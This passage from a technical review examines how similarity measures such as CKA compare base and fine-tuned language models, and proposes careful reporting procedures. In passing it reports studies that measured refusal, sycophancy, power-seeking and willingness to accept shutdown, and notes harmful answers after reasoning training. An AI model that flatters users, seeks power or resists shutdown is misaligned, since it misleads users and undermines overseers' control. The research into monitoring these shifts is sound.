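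### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

*RL's Razor* investigated why models often lose old abilities when they learn new ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. They used either supervised training, in which the model imitated supplied answers, or RL, in which it produced its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones. At the same level of success on the new task, the model kept more of its earlier abilities when trained with RL.

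The researchers ran the original and tuned models on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. They took the double-centred tables used in CKA, kept only the entries for pairs of paragraphs that were close neighbours in both models, and computed the cosine from those entries. For models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised training.

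These figures are not comparable with ordinary CKA scores, although the study's plot caption labels the measure CKA. The printed formula uses the same selected pairs in the numerator and denominator, so it ignores pairs that are neighbours in only one model. If two models shared just one pair of neighbours, their score would be 1 or −1. The researchers' code may instead use each model's own neighbours in the denominator, which would lower the score when the models have different neighbours.

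Like CKA, both versions ignore a vector added to every activation. The score also depends on the choice of paragraphs. A model could respond very differently to harmful requests after training and still score 0.94 on Wikipedia text. The result shows that RL mostly preserved the arrangement of the model's activations on ordinary text, but it doesn't show that the model is still as safe as it was before.

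The gap between the scores may also come from the training answers rather than from RL itself. When the researchers used supervised training on answers from an RL-trained model, the balance between new and old abilities matched that of RL. A similarity score for the resulting model would have been a good test of this explanation, but they don't report one.

Changes in output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence, predicted forgetting better than changes in representations did. In a small network trained on images of digits and clothing, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the distance that activations moved explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The activation distances were not CKA scores, so this doesn't show how well CKA would have predicted forgetting.

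Elcock and colleagues found a similar difference between supervised training and RL when they measured behaviour. They trained four models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had already had alignment training, on maths or programming. They then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) and willingness to accept shutdown. Results changed by an average of 5.0 percentage points after supervised training and 1.5 after RL. After supervised training, results improved about as often as they worsened, so a large change in a model's behaviour did not necessarily make it less safe.

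### Distances between opposite behaviours

To look inside the models, Elcock and colleagues measured distances between average activations instead of using CKA. For each of seven concepts, they collected examples of opposite behaviours, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and calculated each group's average activation. They then divided the distance between the two averages after training by the distance before it. A ratio below 1 means that the averages moved closer together.

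Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes any vector added to both groups, even without a separate centring step, but keeps a shift in only one group. This measure can therefore detect the kind of change that the study of reasoning training missed when it centred harmful and harmless prompts separately.

Across models and training checkpoints, the ratios correlated strongly with behaviour. The correlations were 0.81 for refusal, −0.78 for sycophancy and −0.95 for power-seeking, and the weakest of the seven correlations was 0.57. The researchers suggest that internal distances could help monitor changes in alignment during training.

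That is plausible, but one would have to know the sign of the relationship for each behaviour. Elcock and colleagues suggest that a negative correlation may arise because some behavioural scores run in the opposite direction, which remains possible. They also suggest that it may arise because a direction represents the absence of a behaviour. This cannot be the reason, since swapping the two groups reverses the direction between their averages but does not change the distance between them.

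The strong correlations may also partly reflect the difference between training methods. Supervised training changed both behaviour and distances more than RL did, so pooling the two can produce a high correlation even if the distances barely predict which supervised models changed most in behaviour. Checkpoints from the same training run are also not independent. In supervised training, some behaviours partly recovered while the models' representations kept moving away from those of the original model.

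A ratio of distances also leaves out direction and spread. If training rotated the difference between refusal and compliance by 90 degrees without changing its length, the ratio would be 1. If training shrank every activation by 13%, the ratio would be 0.87, but the groups would be just as easy to separate and CKA would be 1. A lower ratio is evidence of weaker separation only if the variation within the groups has not shrunk as well.

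### The missing comparison with safety-trained models

Few studies appear to use CKA to compare a model before and after safety training alone. The closest evidence comes from Shayegani and colleagues and from Pan and colleagues, who use other measures.

Comparing a publicly available base model with its chat version would not show the effect of safety training alone. Developers usually teach a chat model to follow instructions, use a conversational format and refuse harmful requests during the same stage of development. A low CKA between the two versions could come from any of these changes. Researchers would need to compare two models whose further training differed only in the safety examples.

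Studies of how models lose their refusals are not a substitute, because training can weaken a behaviour without reversing the changes that produced it. In the study of reasoning training, most of the harmful answers followed a long reasoning section, and the original safety-trained models had never written such sections.

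## How should centred similarity be used and reported?

Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version should report CKA, how far the average activation moved, and how much the activations changed after centring. They should report all three for each group of prompts and for the groups combined. CKA alone measures only how similarly two models arrange a given set of inputs, ignoring rotation, overall scale and any offset shared by all the inputs.

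### A procedure in seven steps

1. State the claim and which differences count. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues recommends a measure that ignores exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. CKA can test whether safety training changed how a model groups harmful requests. It can't establish that training left their representation alone, because a uniform shift would also be a change.

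2. Choose inputs that could refute the claim. For safety training, that means harmful prompts, harmless prompts matched to them in topic, length and wording, and a general-purpose set. If the change is specific to safety, the matched harmless prompts should move much less than the harmful ones. Vocabulary needs matching too. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones.

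3. Fix the layer, token position and scaling before computing any scores. Trying many combinations makes a striking score more likely by chance, and a single token or neuron can dominate the result. A full description can be short. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, for example, caps entries at the 95th percentile of absolute values and then scales each activation to unit length.

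4. Centre over exactly the prompts in the comparison. Report the length of the average activation and the typical distance from it, so that readers can see how much centring removed. This varies by layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average activation for each type of token in GPT-2. The typical distance of these from their overall average was about 0.8 times that average's length in early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times in the last.

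5. Use a debiased estimator and specify the whole computation. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out that "CKA" is ambiguous unless the researcher also names the HSIC estimator. The kernel and the form of the output need stating too, since the versions of CKA that Cloos and colleagues found also differ in those.

6. Compare the score with shuffled inputs and with a harmless retraining of the same model. Almost any base model and its tuned version will beat the shuffled baseline, so the second comparison is more demanding. It uses a copy of the base model trained with the same settings and number of steps, but without the safety examples. If CKA with the base model is 0.90 for this copy and 0.88 for the safety-trained model, there is little sign of a change specific to safety.

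7. Report uncertainty over both prompts and training runs. Many prompts can give a precise score for one tuned model, but they can't show whether another run of the same training would give a similar one.

The usual bootstrap, which resamples prompts with replacement, reintroduces self-comparisons that the debiased estimator was meant to remove. Drawing n prompts with replacement from a set of n produces a Gram matrix in which, on average, n − 1 off-diagonal entries compare a prompt with a copy of itself, almost as many as the estimator removed from the diagonal. A simple alternative is to recompute the score on random halves of the prompts, drawn without replacement. For an ordinary average, the spread across halves is about the standard error of the full set, but for CKA it is only a rough guide. Paraphrases of one request should stay in the same half.

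*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests for any similarity at all by computing a p-value. It counts the shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing, adds 1, and divides by the number of shuffles plus 1. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Some statistics become uninformative after centring. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1), whatever the model has learned. For this reason, the paper withdraws evidence from an earlier report by the same researchers.

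The same identity affects a result in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which examined whether separate training runs of sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into simpler features) find the same features. Centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in a small language model from 0.362 to 0.002. The original value of 0.362 is good evidence that a shared component was inflating similarity. But centring pushes the average close to zero for almost any large set, so the value of 0.002 is weak evidence that the centres spread evenly in all directions.

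### Splitting the change between a base and a tuned model

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the activations for prompt i in the base and tuned models, and let μ and ν be their averages over n prompts. The change for each prompt is

yᵢ − xᵢ = (ν − μ) + eᵢ, where eᵢ = (yᵢ − ν) − (xᵢ − μ).

The vector eᵢ is the change in the centred activation. Squaring the right-hand side gives |ν − μ|² + |eᵢ|² + 2(ν − μ)·eᵢ. Both sets of centred activations average zero, so the eᵢ do too, and the last term disappears from the average over prompts:

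(1/n) Σ|yᵢ − xᵢ|² = |ν − μ|² + (1/n) Σ|eᵢ|².

The first term is the squared mean shift, which CKA ignores. The second is the average squared change in the centred activations. The split is exact for any prompts and any kind of training.

In a made-up example, four harmful prompts and four harmless prompts have the same set of four activations in the base model: (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Training raises the third neuron's activation by 4 for harmful prompts and by 1 for harmless ones. It also doubles the second neuron's activation for harmful prompts only.

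| Prompts | Average squared change | Squared mean shift | Centred change | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Harmless | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All eight | 8.75 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.68 |

On the harmless prompts, CKA is 1 even though every activation changed. On the harmful prompts, CKA reflects only the doubled neuron, which accounts for 0.5 of the total change of 16.5.

The total for all eight prompts is the average of the two groups' totals, but more of it now counts as centred change. For two groups with mean shifts δ₁ and δ₂, where the first makes up a share f of the prompts, the combined centred change is the weighted average of the groups' centred changes plus

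f(1 − f)|δ₁ − δ₂|².

Here that is 0.25 + 0.25·3² = 2.5. The extra 2.25 arises because training moved the two groups by different amounts, which you can't see from either group alone. The groups' separate results are still needed, because the combined row doesn't show which group moved.

Raw distances are hard to compare across layers and models, so it helps to divide both parts by the average squared length of the base model's centred activations. In the example, this average is 2.5, and the harmful prompts' squared mean shift is 6.4 times as large.

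If the prompts are a sample from a larger population, the squared mean shift is slightly too high on average, because random differences between prompts don't cancel completely. Subtracting the centred change divided by n − 1 corrects this. For the harmful prompts, the correction lowers the squared mean shift from 16 to 15.83. It matters more when the shift is small.

CKA is still useful alongside the centred change because it ignores rotation and overall rescaling. If training applied one rotation that turned every centred activation by 90 degrees, the centred change would be twice the activations' average squared length, but CKA would still be 1. A large centred change with a high CKA therefore suggests a rotation or an overall rescaling, while a low CKA means that the arrangement of the activations changed in some other way.

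### Comparing models that do not share neurons

The split only works for models that share neurons, so separately trained models need another approach.

For the centred part, a reasonable counterpart is the smallest centred change that any rotation can achieve. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes how to give two representations the same width, either by adding neurons that always output zero or by keeping only the main directions of variation. A researcher can then centre both, find the rotation that brings them closest together, and divide the remaining squared distance by n.

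The averages are harder to compare. A rotation fitted to centred activations is determined only along the directions in which they vary. If the average activation is perpendicular to all those directions, many rotations fit equally well but map the average to different points. A linear regression with an intercept, by contrast, always maps one model's average exactly onto the other's for the prompts used to fit it, so the mean shift on those prompts is zero by construction.

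A better test is to fit the mapping on neutral prompts and apply it to other groups of prompts. For example, a researcher could take the difference between one model's average representations of harmful and harmless prompts, map it to the other model, and check whether it matches the corresponding difference there. This works only if the neutral prompts vary along the relevant directions.

Any such mapping needs checking on new inputs. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to map middle-layer activations from one language model to another. For 20 questions not used in training, the mapped activation was closest to the correct one in 45–50% of cases for three pairs of models that read text from left to right, compared with 5% by chance. The mapping from Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance, so comparing averages through it would have been uninformative.

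### When to keep the average

An uncentred measure is the right choice for studying the offset itself, such as when testing whether training added a common vector to every activation. The mean shift and the average squared change are both suitable. Uncentred alignment is usually a poor choice even here, because it ignores the direction of the shift.

Keeping the average can also make sense when a score has to increase steadily with some quantity. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) scores how strongly a sentence expresses a narrative, using the cosine between the sentence's embedding and a direction for that narrative. All the embeddings also share a background direction perpendicular to the narrative directions.

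Suppose an embedding of length 1 turns by an angle θ from the background direction towards the narrative direction. Its cosine with the narrative direction is sin θ, which rises all the way to 90 degrees. Subtracting γ times the background direction and scaling back to unit length changes the score to

sin θ/√(1 − 2γ cos θ + γ²).

With γ = 0.5, the centred cosine with the narrative direction reaches 1 at 60 degrees, then falls to 0.89 at 90 degrees. A sentence that expresses only the narrative would therefore score lower than one that mixes it with background. The rescaling causes this reversal, since subtraction alone leaves the dot product with the narrative direction at sin θ, which keeps rising up to 90 degrees. The objection therefore applies to centred cosines but not to CKA, which doesn't rescale individual inputs.

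### Testing whether a measure responds to the right changes

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging similarity measures by behaviour. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do, and ignore those that don't. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or the random seed used in training.
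2. Pick a reference, usually the representation with the highest accuracy on some task.
3. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two.

The researchers applied this to orthogonal Procrustes, CKA and a version of CCA that gives more weight to important directions. For versions of the language model BERT, the correlations included:

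| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment, using a probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | Sentiment, using a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
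| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when layers varied and worst when the researchers deleted directions of variation, starting with those with the least variance. They counted a deletion as detectable if it changed the representation more than a new random seed did. Comparing safety training with a harmless retraining follows the same reasoning. In BERT's last layer, CKA detected the deletions only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy on sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. CKA could similarly miss a safety-relevant change confined to directions with little variance.

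The bottom two rows give reason not to predict a model's behaviour on unusual inputs from its representations of ordinary ones. The third row is more encouraging, but it also shows that training runs can differ widely. Its 100 models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT with different seeds, and their accuracy on the shortcut sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, so a single fine-tuned model is weak evidence about a training method.

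*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 24 measures and six tests. The tests included distinguishing models trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels, and models that relied on artificial shortcuts from those that didn't. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for networks that process graphs.

Two of the benchmark's measures fit the same kind of rotation to centred activations, but only one first scales each whole representation to the same size. For BERT, the measure with scaling scored 0.49 at separating models by how random their training labels were, while the one without scored 0.86. For a graph network, the correlation with differences in output was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without. Overall scale can therefore help or hurt a comparison, depending on the question.

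Neither Ding and colleagues nor the ReSi benchmark scored the same measure with and without centring. Ding and colleagues centred everything, and the ReSi researchers leave a systematic study of preprocessing to future work. The case for centring in CKA still rests mainly on algebra and older experiments with kernels. Running CKA with and without centring on the Ding and ReSi tests would be a simple way to measure how much centring helps with neural networks.

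Later tests use other standards. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well measures separate families of models, and recommended choosing a measure suited to the distinction one wants to make. Its standard assumes that families should look different, an assumption the paper acknowledges may sometimes be wrong. *From Layers to Networks* tested its new measures on ReSi and a second public benchmark.

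A higher similarity score also doesn't always mean that models behave more similarly. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) split ImageNet images by whether two models made the same prediction. Measures based on the whole arrangement of representations gave higher similarity on the images where the predictions disagreed. Only a measure based on ten nearest neighbours gave slightly lower similarity on those images.

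### What probes and interventions add

A similarity score cannot show that a difference in representations causes a difference in behaviour. Neither can a probe, which only tests whether the activations contain some information. An intervention is a more direct test of cause, because researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes.

*Convergence Without Understanding* used both on language models solving 800 reasoning problems. Probes trained on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly were 66% accurate on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of predictions. The researchers conclude that models share information about correctness without using it.

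That goes somewhat further than the evidence. The probes were barely better than guessing, so the removed directions may have captured little of the information, and the models may store it elsewhere as well. The experiment does show why a probe's success is not enough to identify a cause. High similarity isn't enough either, since CKA in the same study was 0.86 between untrained models and 0.61 between trained ones. Some of that similarity may be due to chance, because the study used the ordinary CKA formula.

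*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that high representational similarity guarantees similar performance, but similar performance does not guarantee high representational similarity. The guarantee depends on the kind of predictor applied to the representations. The fixed later layers of a chat model can respond to an added vector that does not affect CKA, so a high CKA score is not evidence of unchanged behaviour.

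Cárdenas Piepereit also tested the mappings causally, by inserting mapped activations into the receiving model while it wrote an answer and checking whether the answer matched the original question. When mapping from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the answers matched in 23.3% of 30 trials, and in none when the inserted activation came from a different question. The answers never matched for the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the receiver, even though those mappings had correctly identified 45% and 50% of the new questions.

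For a base model and its tuned version, separating the mean shift from the centred change suggests which interventions to try. Adding the mean shift, ν − μ, to the base model's activations tests whether it is enough to produce the new behaviour. Subtracting it from the tuned model's activations tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Random vectors of the same length provide a control, because a large enough disturbance can alter almost any output. If the mean shift has no effect, the cause may be the centred change or a constant vector other than ν − μ.

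### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Two models arrange these inputs alike | Debiased CKA above the shuffled baseline, both within groups of inputs and on all of them, plus a neighbour-based measure |
| Models become more alike as they improve | The same trend across many models, with layers fixed in advance and corrections for chance |
| Training barely changed a representation | A small mean shift and a small centred change in every prompt group, at several layers and token positions |
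| Safety training moved harmful prompts selectively | Both parts of the change for harmful and matched harmless prompts, separately and combined |
| The safety examples caused the change in representation | A clearly larger change than in several harmless retrainings with the same settings |
| A model still contains certain information | A probe that works on new inputs and does better than on a model that never learned the information |
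| A change in representation causes a behaviour | The behaviour appears when researchers add the change to the base model and disappears when they remove it from the tuned model, while random changes of equal size have no such effect |
| A tuned model is as safe as before | Tests of its behaviour, including on unusual and adversarial prompts |
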